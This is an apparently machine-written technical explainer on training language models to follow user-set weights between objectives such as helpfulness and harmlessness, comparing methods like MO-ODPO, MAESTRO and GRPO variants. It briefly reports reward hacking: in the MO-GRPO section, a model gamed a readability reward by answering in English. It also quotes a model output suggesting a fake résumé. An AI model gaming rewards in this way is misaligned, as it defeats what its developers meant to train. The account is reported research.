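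Some answer always ranks first, so every request can be met. The model learns to write the best of several attempts, which is closer to the aim of reinforcement learning than to matching a score. But it can only learn from answers that appear in the sample. If one answer in 100 has the right balance, a batch of 16 contains one only 15 per cent of the time.

The method also discards the other answers, while Rewards-in-Context keeps many of them with their labels. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two similar approaches in theory and concluded that learning from low-scoring attempts can reduce the amount of data needed, although the model may have to be larger to represent the different targets. On Mistral 7B, Directional Preference Alignment let users control the balance between helpfulness and verbosity and stayed competitive with DPO, though length is presumably one of the easier qualities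 for a model to control.

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) first fine-tunes the model with the requested conditions in the prompt, much as SteerLM does, and then adds a version of DPO that also includes the conditions. The model can then learn from comparisons between answers as well as by imitation. Gupta and colleagues object that the method requires a score on every objective for every training answer, while most preference datasets cover only one objective. Reward models can fill in the missing scores, as they do in Rewards-in-Context, but they add their own errors.

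### The original results and later comparisons

In the 2024 experiments on Llama 2 7B, Rewards-in-Context produced a better front than both Rewarded Soups and separate reinforcement-learning runs for two pairs of objectives on the assistant task and two on summaries of Reddit posts. The first stage took 54 GPU hours, and each online round took about 50 more.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context may owe much of its advantage on the summaries to its starting point. The base model's summaries were already very faithful to the posts, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning made them less so. Rewards-in-Context started from the base model, while the competing methods started from the fine-tuned model and had trouble recovering that faithfulness.

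Rewards-in-Context did less well in later comparisons. Lee and colleagues also used Llama 2 7B, and their reinforcement-learning method, MAESTRO, beat Rewards-in-Context across the whole range of preferences on the assistant tasks.

Gupta and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context on PaLM 2 models with roughly the same compute as their own method, MO-ODPO. They started every method from an instruction-tuned model, which removes the difference in starting points. On the summary task, they compared the fronts after one, two and three epochs (passes through the training data). Rewards-in-Context had a well-spread front early on, but it didn't improve with further training. MO-ODPO's rewards were already higher after one epoch, but its front was narrow and widened considerably only after that. The pattern was similar on the dialogue task.

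Gupta and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the cause, and the Bayes formula supports this. Once the model reproduces the labelled answers in the right proportions, further training on the same answers changes it little. Rewards-in-Context gets new answers only in its occasional online rounds, whereas MO-ODPO generates and scores new ones at every training step.

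## Training on the model's own answers

MO-ODPO (Multi-Objective Online DPO) needs questions but no recorded answers. The model writes two answers to each question, reward models score them, and a DPO update makes the better one more likely. The preference vector in the prompt determines which answer counts as better.

### One training step

Take the hunting question again, with invented scores. A single step in the method of Gupta and colleagues goes like this:

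1. The program samples a preference vector from a Dirichlet distribution and rounds the weights to one decimal place. Say it gets 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
2. It writes these weights in front of the question.
3. The current model reads the longer prompt and writes two answers. One lists animals to hunt, and the other suggests wildlife photography instead.
4. The reward models score both answers. They see only the original question, so the requested weights can't affect the scores. The list gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the photography answer gets 0.4 and 0.8.
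5. The program computes the weighted rewards, 0.69 for the list and 0.52 for photography, and labels the list as preferred.
6. An update with the DPO loss, using the longer prompt as x, raises the probability of the list relative to the photography answer.

The next question gets a new preference vector. The reference model in the loss never trained on prompts with weights. Gupta and colleagues found that including the weights in its prompts made no difference to their results.

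The label in step 5 records only which of the two weighted rewards is higher. A pair with rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 gets the same label as a pair with rewards of 0.69 and 0.52, and the loss treats them alike.

Prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning takes the size of the reward gap into account. Gupta and colleagues compared their method, MO-ODPO, with one version of this approach, P-MORL. In P-MORL, the model also reads the weights in its prompt, but the change to an answer's probability depends on how far the answer's weighted reward is above or below a baseline. P-MORL originally let users only switch each objective on or off, so Gupta and colleagues gave it the same decimal weights as MO-ODPO. Another version, MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues, uses PPO to estimate a separate advantage for each objective (how much better the answer scored than expected) and adds up the advantages using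 the weights from the prompt.

### How well it worked

Gupta and colleagues trained two small PaLM 2 models, XS and XXS, on dialogue and on summarising Reddit posts. Dialogue was scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. Summaries had one reward for overall quality, which favoured comprehensive summaries, and one for factual consistency, which favoured short ones. The researchers compared MO-ODPO with P-MORL, Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and "ODPO Soups", which merges specialists trained by online DPO. To keep compute similar, they trained MO-ODPO and P-MORL for two epochs and each of the two specialists in a soup for one.

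They then requested 11 preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and plotted the average rewards. On both tasks and with both model sizes, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, P-MORL and Rewards-in-Context, and its points were evenly spaced. P-MORL's front was less steerable. ODPO Soups reached the highest reward on each single objective and had a very wide front, but its intermediate trade-offs were worse. The specialist models might be better for someone who only wants to maximize one objective.

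A model can learn to exploit the reward models it trains on, so Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as a judge. It compared 1,000 answers from MO-ODPO with those of each competitor, at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped positions, and a method won a question only if its answer was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than its competitors', with the smallest lead over P-MORL. These results are good evidence of answer quality but weaker evidence of steerability, because two widely separated requests can't show whether the model distinguishes 0.6 from 0.7.

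One sample shows how the two goals can diverge. Both models were asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With helpfulness weighted at 80 per cent, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while P-MORL's model suggested a fake résumé with made-up skills. With harmlessness weighted at 80 per cent, both declined. MO-ODPO's model gave the better answer by most standards, but P-MORL's answer changed more when the weights changed. Gupta and colleagues caution that weights in the prompt can guide the outcome but cannot guarantee it.

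### Which pairs teach the model to read the weights

The loss may explain why MO-ODPO's front widened mostly after the first epoch. This is analysis, not an experimental result, and Gupta and colleagues don't report the figures needed to test it directly.

The table shows how the weighted rewards change with the helpfulness weight for the hunting pair and for another pair, in which one answer is better on both objectives.

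| Helpfulness weight | List (0.9, 0.2) | Photography (0.4, 0.8) | Good answer (0.9, 0.8) | Poor answer (0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | **0.72** | **0.82** | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | **0.60** | **0.85** | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | **0.62** | 0.56 | **0.86** | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | **0.76** | 0.48 | **0.88** | 0.36 |

The list and the photography answer swap ranks when the helpfulness weight passes 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, so the model has to use the weight to predict the label for that pair. The good answer beats the poor one under every preference vector, and the model can learn from that pair while ignoring the weights.

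In general, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between two answers' scores on the two objectives. The order can change only if d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, and it changes at a first weight of

|d₂| / ( |d₁| + |d₂| )

A pair with a threshold of 0.02 is hardly more useful than one with no threshold, because it gets the same label under nearly every request.

If training samples preference vectors uniformly, the list wins about 45 per cent of the time. A model that ignores the preference weights can do no better on this pair than learn those odds, which gives a loss of 0.689, compared with 0.693 for a model that has learned nothing. On the other pair, a model can bring the loss close to zero without using the weights. Early in training, then, it can make fast progress by writing better answers whatever the request. This fits the high but narrow front after one epoch, though there are other possible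 explanations, such as the prefix being a small part of a long prompt.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can also learn to ignore the weights in its prompt. The non-controllable baseline in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) is a PPO agent that isn't given the weights. Such an agent learns the behavior that scores best on average over the sampled preferences. If the sampling treats two objectives alike, that average is the same as weighting them equally, so a model that ignores its prompt gives everyone the equal-weights answer.

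### How common the useful pairs are

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) describes choosing the preferred answer in a pair separately for each objective, which can produce conflicting choices. If scores follow a normal distribution, the choices for two objectives conflict on a random pair of answers with probability arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the objectives. This probability is 50 per cent for unrelated objectives and about 73 per cent for harmlessness and helpfulness, using Lee and colleagues' correlation of −0.65. Their figure covers answers to different questions, and the correlation may differ for two answers to the same question.

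*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which pairs of answers to the same prompt to label. Conflicting pairs, where different objectives favour different answers, made up 50 to 60 per cent of its choices on a dataset with helpfulness and harmlessness, 29 to 44 per cent on one with four fairly similar objectives, and 58 to 80 per cent on one with five. The shares in a random sample may well be lower, because the method tends to favour conflicting pairs. It looks for labels that differ from the model's current preference, and that preference can't match two objectives that contradict each other.

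Some earlier methods discard conflicting pairs as harmful. When Vu and colleagues excluded them and used the same labelling budget on other pairs, average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, though usually only slightly. Their models had no preference vector in the prompt, so the result suggests that conflicting pairs are useful in general but doesn't show that they teach a model to use the weights. The case against discarding them is stronger for a preference-conditioned model, because if every training pair had the same winner under every request, the labels would contain no information about what the weights mean.

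Even a conflicting pair teaches the meaning of the weights only indirectly. Both answers come from the same prompt, with the same preference vector, so the loss never compares one answer under two requests. For example, it can make the list more likely than the photography answer at (0.7, 0.3), but it has no term that compares the list's probability at (0.7, 0.3) with its probability at (0.2, 0.8). The model has to learn that difference from separate updates, mostly on different questions, since two epochs give each question at most two preference vectors. With unlimited training, the model would learn the best answer to each request and so would respond correctly when the request changes, but with limited training it might not. MI-EPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, adds a loss term meant to tie answers more closely to the request.

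The supply of useful pairs may also shrink as training succeeds. Once the model reliably gives hunting lists at (0.9, 0.1), both of its answers will usually be lists, and few pairs at that setting will contain both a list and a refusal. The preference vectors sampled in training matter too. If every sampled weight is above 0.8, the same answer will always win in a pair with a threshold of 0.55.

### How unequal scales change the request

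As the refusal scored on a tenfold scale showed, a reward that varies more than another has more influence than its weight suggests.

The size of the effect is easiest to work out for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the answer's advantage. With several objectives, developers usually add up the weighted rewards first. Let μᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of objective i within the group, and σ the standard deviation of the weighted reward. An answer's advantage is then

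Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − μᵢ) / σ = Σᵢ (wᵢσᵢ / σ) · zᵢ

where zᵢ = (rᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ is the score in standard deviations. On this common scale, the weight that objective i really gets is proportional to wᵢσᵢ.

Suppose two uncorrelated objectives have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Multiplying equal weights by these standard deviations gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the request acts like weights of (0.8, 0.2). A request for (0.8, 0.2) acts like (0.94, 0.06). The user would have to request (0.2, 0.8) to get an equal balance.

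Pair labels have the same problem. With equal weights and normally distributed scores, the label in this example would match the first objective's choice 92 per cent of the time and the second's only 58 per cent, where chance would give 50.

The problem is worse when the objectives conflict. If their correlation is −0.65 instead of zero, the advantage at equal weights has a correlation of about −0.47 with the second objective. Training would then lower the score on that objective, even though the user weighted both equally.

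Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are summed without weights, GRPO's advantages correlate most strongly with the rewards that vary most. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning symbolic music into programs, makes the same point about weighted rewards. To correct this, Ichihara and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before adding, so the advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards zᵢ. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its scale.

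The test task was translation from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B translating into Japanese, measured by how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each model's translations to those of the untrained model.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
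| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model was trained with a readability score that penalised difficult Japanese words, and in the published example it avoided them by writing in English. When it translated into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent for MO-GRPO.

Much of this gap comes from a badly designed reward. When Ichihara and colleagues heavily penalised outputs in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such outputs fell to 1.2 per cent and its win rate rose to 71.5 per cent, against 74.0 for MO-GRPO. Another test, on following general instructions, combined a quality score that favours long answers with a score for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the first and lowered the second, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's result the right one for two conflicting rewards, but it also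 means that training achieved very little.

### Separate normalisation with weights

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same remedy for a different problem. Suppose each answer can earn two rewards of 0 or 1, and the model writes two answers. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer earns both. It then normalises again over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of objectives.

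GDPO's gains over GRPO were moderate. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO to call software tools averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. On competition mathematics with a limit on answer length, a small DeepSeek model solved 29.4 per cent of the AIME problems after training with GDPO and 23.1 per cent after training with GRPO. Before this training, the model solved 29.8 per cent but exceeded the length limit 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent after GDPO.

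GDPO also accepts weights, which multiply the normalised advantages. Liu and colleagues tested whether changing them had the intended effect by training a larger DeepSeek model with the weight on correct answers fixed at 1 and the weight on staying within the length limit set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Staying within the limit was so much easier than answering correctly that the model maximised the length reward anyway. The weights worked more predictably when the model received the length reward only for correct answers.

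Neither team tested its method with a preference vector in the prompt, which is the test that matters most here. Ichihara and colleagues used equal weights throughout and left a weighted version to future work. Liu and colleagues fixed the weights for each training run. Their length experiment is still a warning for preference-conditioned models, because it shows that putting rewards on the same scale doesn't ensure that behaviour will change to match a change in the weights.

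### When normalisation amplifies noise

Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that differences in reward reflect real differences in quality. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each reward as a true value f plus noise with variance τ². The variance of the rewards in a group is then roughly Var(f) + τ². If the answers are about equally good, Var(f) is small, and the division enlarges what is mostly noise to the size of a real difference.

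They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a learned reward model, with and without the division. Leaving out the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. It made little difference on mathematics, where a checker gives an exact 0 or 1. But dropping the division can fail when there are several rewards. When Liu and colleagues did so in the tool-calling task, the model got the required format right 0 per cent of the time.

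Normalising each objective separately can also amplify the noise in one objective until it hides the signal in another. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and one reward that the model has almost mastered. That reward still fluctuates by only ±0.05, but GDPO scales this noise up to ±1.41, nearly as large as the ±1.73 of a reward that still shows real differences. The noise is enough to reverse the order of two answers.

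The same thing could happen with preference weights. Suppose a question about baking bread is asked at 20 per cent helpfulness and 80 per cent harmlessness. Every answer is harmless, so the harmlessness scores differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.02, compared with 0.2 for the helpfulness scores. A plain weighted sum gives helpfulness an effective weight of 0.71, which seems right, because the most helpful answer is the best choice when none are harmful. Normalising the scores separately restores harmlessness to its requested 80 per cent, so most of the weight goes to noise.

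SAW multiplies each objective's contribution by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is low for a reward that has settled near its maximum. Adding this to GDPO raised the total score for summaries from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20. He and colleagues also used no preference vectors in the prompt. Their factor can be combined with fixed weights, but it changes during training. If it were 0.1 for the first objective and 0.4 for the second, a request for (0.8, 0.2) would weight the two equally, and later in training the same request would result in a different weighting.

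MO-ODPO can't simply adopt separate normalisation, because it compares only two answers at a time. With two answers, normalising an objective's scores keeps only which answer scored higher. The objective with the larger weight would then decide every conflicting pair, so requests for 0.6 and 0.9 would produce identical labels. The label for every conflicting pair would switch at 0.5, including the hunting pair, which otherwise switches at 0.55.

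Fixed scales look like a better fit. Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and using those values throughout training. This also stopped the model from exploiting the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. A fixed scale keeps small differences small on the bread question and still stops one reward from dominating everywhere. Gupta and colleagues use a simple version, rescaling rewards to roughly 0 to 1, but two rewards with the same range can still have different spreads. The scales also need to be re-estimated for new kinds of prompts, since Ichihara and colleagues found that the means and standard deviations differed between domains.

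Another option is to skip prompts whose answers all score about the same. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied agents that act over several turns and sorted training prompts by the variance of the reward within each prompt. When the variance was low, the reward contributed little to the update, while the contribution from the regularisation penalties stayed the same size. Those penalties do not depend on the input, and the agents drifted towards reasoning that looked varied but had little to do with the task. Training only on high-variance prompts made the reasoning depend more on the input and improved performance.

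Wang and colleagues didn't study preference vectors, and their filter would need a change to work with them. At a helpfulness weight of 0.55, the hunting list and the photography answer have almost the same weighted reward, so a filter on weighted reward would drop the question. A filter on the separate scores would keep the question and both answers, which can teach the model what the weights mean.

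## Which preferences the model meets in training

Users may request anything from pure helpfulness to pure harmlessness, so the developer has to decide how often each kind of request comes up in training. If a request is rare, the model gets little practice at it.

### Dirichlet sampling

Gupta and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and Xie and colleagues all draw their preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter per objective, the concentration α, and the probability density of a preference vector is proportional to

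w₁^(α₁−1) · w₂^(α₂−1) · … · w_N^(α_N−1)

If every concentration is 1, the exponents are zero and all preference vectors are equally likely. With equal concentrations below 1, the density rises as a weight approaches zero, so many samples put nearly all the weight on one objective. With equal concentrations above 1, samples cluster around equal weights. Unequal concentrations favour one objective. For example, concentrations of 3 and 1 give the first objective 75 per cent of the weight on average.

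The table shows what this means for two objectives with the same concentration.

| Concentration | One weight is above 0.9 | Both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6 | Vector rounds to (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% | 19% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% | under 0.01% |

The last column applies to methods such as MO-ODPO that round weights to one decimal place. Even with uniform sampling, a weight of 0 comes up half as often as a weight of 0.1, because only numbers below 0.05 round to 0.

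Extreme requests also become rarer as objectives are added. Under uniform sampling, the chance that one weight exceeds 0.9 is 20 per cent with two objectives, 3 per cent with three and 0.4 per cent with four.

A low concentration gives the model a lot of practice at purely helpful and purely harmless answers, but little at compromises. A high concentration does the reverse, and the requests may be so similar that one kind of answer suits nearly all of them. With a concentration of 5, for example, a pair of answers whose ranking switches at a helpfulness weight of 0.9 gets the same label in 99.9 per cent of samples.

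### Two opposite collapses

Gupta and colleagues trained MO-ODPO with several concentrations and found that the wrong choice could ruin steerability. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, a model trained with a low concentration could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, and a higher concentration made it more steerable. On the summarisation task, a high concentration made the model's answers cluster around a single point on the Pareto front.

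MO-ODPO and its reinforcement-learning competitor, P-MORL, both worked best with a concentration of 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summaries. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a suitable sampling distribution easily prevents collapse.

The best concentration can also depend on the objectives, even when the task stays the same. Lee and colleagues trained models on dialogue with concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5. A concentration of 5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed and a concentration of 0.5 recovered it.

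How strongly the objectives conflict may explain the different results. High concentration worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, where the rank correlation between the two rewards was −0.65. It failed for humour and helpfulness, where the correlation was −0.35, and for summaries, where the correlation was −0.19 between the two rewards that Lee and colleagues used. However, the failure on summaries comes from Gupta and colleagues, who used different reward models.

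The thresholds at which pairs of answers switch rank may explain this. If two objectives conflict strongly and have similar spreads, an answer that gains on one usually loses about as much on the other, so most thresholds lie near 0.5. Weights close to 0.5 then produce varied labels, so the model has to use the weights to get them right. Extreme weights are far from the thresholds, so the model can get most labels right by treating the request as a switch between "helpful" and "harmless", which would produce the two-sided collapse. If the conflict is weaker, the thresholds spread out towards 0 and 1. Weights sampled near 0.5 then miss many of them, and the model can do well in training with one kind of answer.

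This is a hypothesis based on three cases. It also fits a result in *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024), where steerability on Reddit summaries improved as the concentration fell from 1.0 to 0.3, though rewards sometimes dropped slightly.

Sampling isn't the only cause of collapse. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B and tried concentrations of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but the front stayed collapsed. Extra epochs raised the rewards slightly without spreading the front. They suspect that the method needs a starting model whose answers already differ enough on both objectives. The original experiments used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all its parameters, while Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters.

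### Choosing the requests that go worst

Gupta and colleagues left better sampling to future work. MAESTRO adjusts the concentrations during training so the model trains more on the requests it handles worst.

Ordinary training maximises the average weighted reward over a fixed distribution of preference vectors. Suppose the weighted reward is 1.0 for 90 per cent of requests and 0.5 for the other 10 per cent. Changing these rewards to 1.1 and 0.4 raises the average from 0.95 to 1.03, so ordinary training favours the change even though it lowers the reward for the requests where it was already lowest.

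MAESTRO instead aims for

max_θ min_α E[ J(θ, w) ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the list of concentrations, and J(θ, w) for the average weighted reward when the prompt requests w. The model maximises this quantity, while a second process, the adversary, changes the concentrations to minimise it.

The example assumes that improving answers to common requests makes answers to rare ones worse. Lee and colleagues point out that if one model could answer every request optimally, it would be optimal under any sampling distribution. The choice of distribution matters because real models have limited capacity and training.

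The adversary chooses a Dirichlet distribution over preference vectors, which keeps some variety in the requests the model trains on. If it chose only the worst vector, the model would train on that request alone, and the choice could change abruptly as the model improved. MAESTRO limits each concentration parameter to between 0.001 and 100. With two objectives, even when both parameters are at 100, the weights still vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

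Training goes like this:

1. Every concentration starts at 1, which makes the sampling uniform.
2. The program draws eight questions, each with its own preference vector. The model answers them, and the reward models score the answers.
3. The program turns each score into a smoothed rank between 0 and 1. It takes the differences between this score and the other seven on the same objective, applies the logistic function σ to each, and averages the results. The payoff of an answer, R, is the sum of its ranks multiplied by the requested weights.
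4. The program updates the concentrations to make preference vectors with low payoffs more likely.
5. It draws 64 more questions with preference vectors from the new distribution, and a PPO update trains the model on the answers. This update uses the original scores, not the ranks.
6. The program returns to step 2.

The ranks keep an objective with large numbers from dominating step 4, but some differences in scale remain because σ turns a gap of 0.1 into 0.52 and a gap of 3 into 0.95. The exact payoff seems to matter little. When Lee and colleagues instead rescaled each reward by its minimum and maximum, the fronts were close to the originals.

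### One update of the concentrations

For each objective i, the program computes

gᵢ = average of (R − R̄) · ( ln wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + … + α_N) )

where R̄ is the average payoff in the batch and ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function). The second bracket is positive if raising αᵢ would make this preference vector more likely. The program then multiplies αᵢ by exp(−η·gᵢ), with a step size η of 0.1 for two objectives. If the vectors that a higher αᵢ would favour have below-average payoffs, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ rises. Because the update multiplies, the concentrations always stay positive.

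This example uses invented payoffs and four answers instead of eight. Both concentrations are 1, so the second bracket is ln wᵢ + 1.

| Preference vector | Payoff | Payoff minus average | ln w₁ + 1 | ln w₂ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.89 | −1.30 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.6 | +0.1 | −1.30 | 0.89 |

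Multiplying the third column by the fourth and averaging gives g₁ = −0.0245, and g₂ is the same. Both concentrations rise from 1 to about 1.0025, which makes balanced requests slightly more common.

If the last two requests had the low payoffs instead, the concentrations would become 0.9935 and 1.0065, and the sample would shift towards the second objective.

Small steps are sensible because eight answers give a noisy estimate, but they can still add up. BeaverTails, one of the dialogue datasets, has about 30,000 training questions, or roughly 470 updates per epoch. If every update were as large as the first one here, the concentrations would end at about 3.

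### How much the adversary helps

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with versions that used a fixed concentration of 0.5, 1 or 5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered about the same range as the best fixed choice, 5, with better rewards all along the front. MAESTRO's advantage was much larger for humour and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions covered the difficult trade-offs.

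This is the most direct evidence for the adversary, but Lee and colleagues report it only as plotted fronts. It also does not show whether the concentrations need to keep changing or whether fixed values, such as 0.7 or 2, would have worked as well. Training a new model with the adversary's final concentrations, fixed from the start, would help settle this.

They do give figures for the worst-served preference, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. For each method, they computed the average weighted reward at each of 11 preference vectors and took the lowest. The table includes Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each expert on a mixture of objectives.

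| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **0.760** | **1.084** | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | **−0.184** |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |

On the two dialogue pairs, MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups was far larger than the variation between seeds, which was at most 0.09 for either method. MAESTRO also had the smallest gap between its best-served and worst-served preferences on both pairs. This is weaker evidence, because a model that ignores its prompt can also have a small gap.

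These figures show that MAESTRO as a whole does well on dialogue, even on the preference it serves worst. It is unclear how much of this comes from the adversary, because the other methods differ from MAESTRO in many ways and the table has no version of MAESTRO with fixed sampling.

MAESTRO came fourth of five on summaries. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the two rewards conflicting only weakly, which leaves little trade-off to learn. When they replaced the summary-quality reward model with another, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers whatever the weights. Even separate models, each trained for one preference vector, differed only slightly, so a sampling method can do little to help.

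### When a low reward is the best available

A request can have a low reward because the model needs more training on it or because no answer could score much higher, and the adversary may fail to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a model always gives the best answer to the hunting question. The table lists its weighted rewards and the payoffs if these three answers made up a whole batch.

| Preference vector | Best answer | Weighted reward | Payoff |
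|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | List of animals | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | List with a licence reminder | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| (0, 1) | Refusal | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The balanced request has the lowest reward and payoff, so the adversary would sample more requests like it, even though the model has nothing left to learn in this case.

This holds beyond the example. The weighted reward for any one answer is a straight line as the weight changes, and the best achievable reward at each weight is the highest of these lines. The best achievable reward is therefore a convex function of the weight, so its value at equal weights can never exceed the average of its values at the two extremes.

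MAESTRO's payoff does solve a related problem, which is that average scores differ between objectives. If harmlessness scores average −2 and helpfulness scores average 1, requests for harmlessness have low weighted rewards however good the answers are. The payoff removes this difference by comparing each score only with other scores on the same objective. When the scores in a batch are close together, the payoff is roughly the weighted reward minus the batch's weighted average. But that average is linear in the weights, so subtracting it does not remove the dip in the middle.

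Lee and colleagues observed this pattern, with the weighted reward far higher at the two extremes than near the centre. They conclude that the adversary concentrates on "genuinely conflicting interior trade-offs". This focus may be useful, since compromises are often hard to learn, but the low rewards alone don't show that the model needed more practice there. They also describe the payoff as a heuristic, not an exact measure of the quantity in the max-min objective.

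A steady drift towards the centre could collapse the front for humour and helpfulness, as a concentration of 5 did. MAESTRO avoided this, perhaps because it starts with uniform sampling and moves away from it slowly. The payoff may also limit the drift. If a model ignores its prompt, its ranks no longer depend on the request, so every preference vector has an expected payoff of about 0.5 and the push towards the centre disappears. However, nothing then pushes the sample back towards the extremes.

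A better signal would be the gap between the reward the model gets and the best reward it could get for the same request. Measuring that gap requires a good estimate of the best reward, such as the reward of a separate model trained for that preference vector. A developer could train a few such models as reference points, or check whether more training on a given preference vector still raises the model's reward.

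Another option is to set in advance the order in which the model sees different preferences. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduces LambdaMix, which starts with equal weights and gradually widens the range during training. LambdaMix uses the preference vector to mix small sets of added parameters instead of writing it into the prompt. Its schedule ignores the rewards, so it doesn't give extra training to preferences whose low scores can't be improved, but it also can't adjust if some preferences turn out to be hard to learn.

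One of their tests trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on helpfulness and harmlessness, using only equal weights. The model's average helpfulness changed by just 0.12 points across the 11 requests, compared with 1.93 points under the widening schedule. This is strong evidence that a model needs varied requests in training, but a comparison with uniform sampling would be needed to show that the gradual widening itself helps.

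## How closely trained models follow the request

A user who changes "helpfulness 0.5" to "helpfulness 0.6" expects a slightly more helpful answer. To test whether a model responds this way, researchers usually plot its average scores for 11 preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the model follows the weights, the points lie well apart and in the same order as the vectors.

### What the usual measures show

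Researchers summarize these plots with a few metrics, and a model can score well on most of them even if its responses barely change with the request. The table compares three invented models, each tested with only two requests. Helpfulness comes first in each list of weights or scores.

| Model | Average scores at (0.8, 0.2) | Average scores at (0.2, 0.8) | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst-served request | Distance between points |
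|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.80) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| B | (0.90, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.90) | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| C | (0.30, 0.90) | (0.90, 0.30) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

Hypervolume is the size of the region between a reference point, here (0, 0), and the front. The mean inner product is the average weighted reward, using the weights given in each request. The worst-served request is the one with the lowest weighted reward. Model A scores highest on all three measures, although its answers hardly change from one request to another. Model C is Model B with the two requests swapped, and both have the same hypervolume because the measure ignores which request produced which point.

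Users with either of these preferences get a slightly higher weighted reward from Model A than from Model B. But Model A's poor steerability matters to someone with a more extreme preference, such as the operator of a children's site who cares only about harmlessness. That operator would get about 0.80 from Model A and could get 0.90 from Model B.

The mean inner product does reflect following, but it mixes it with general quality. If the set of requests treats two objectives alike, a little algebra splits the measure into

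average of the two mean scores + Cov(w₁, J₁) + Cov(w₂, J₂)

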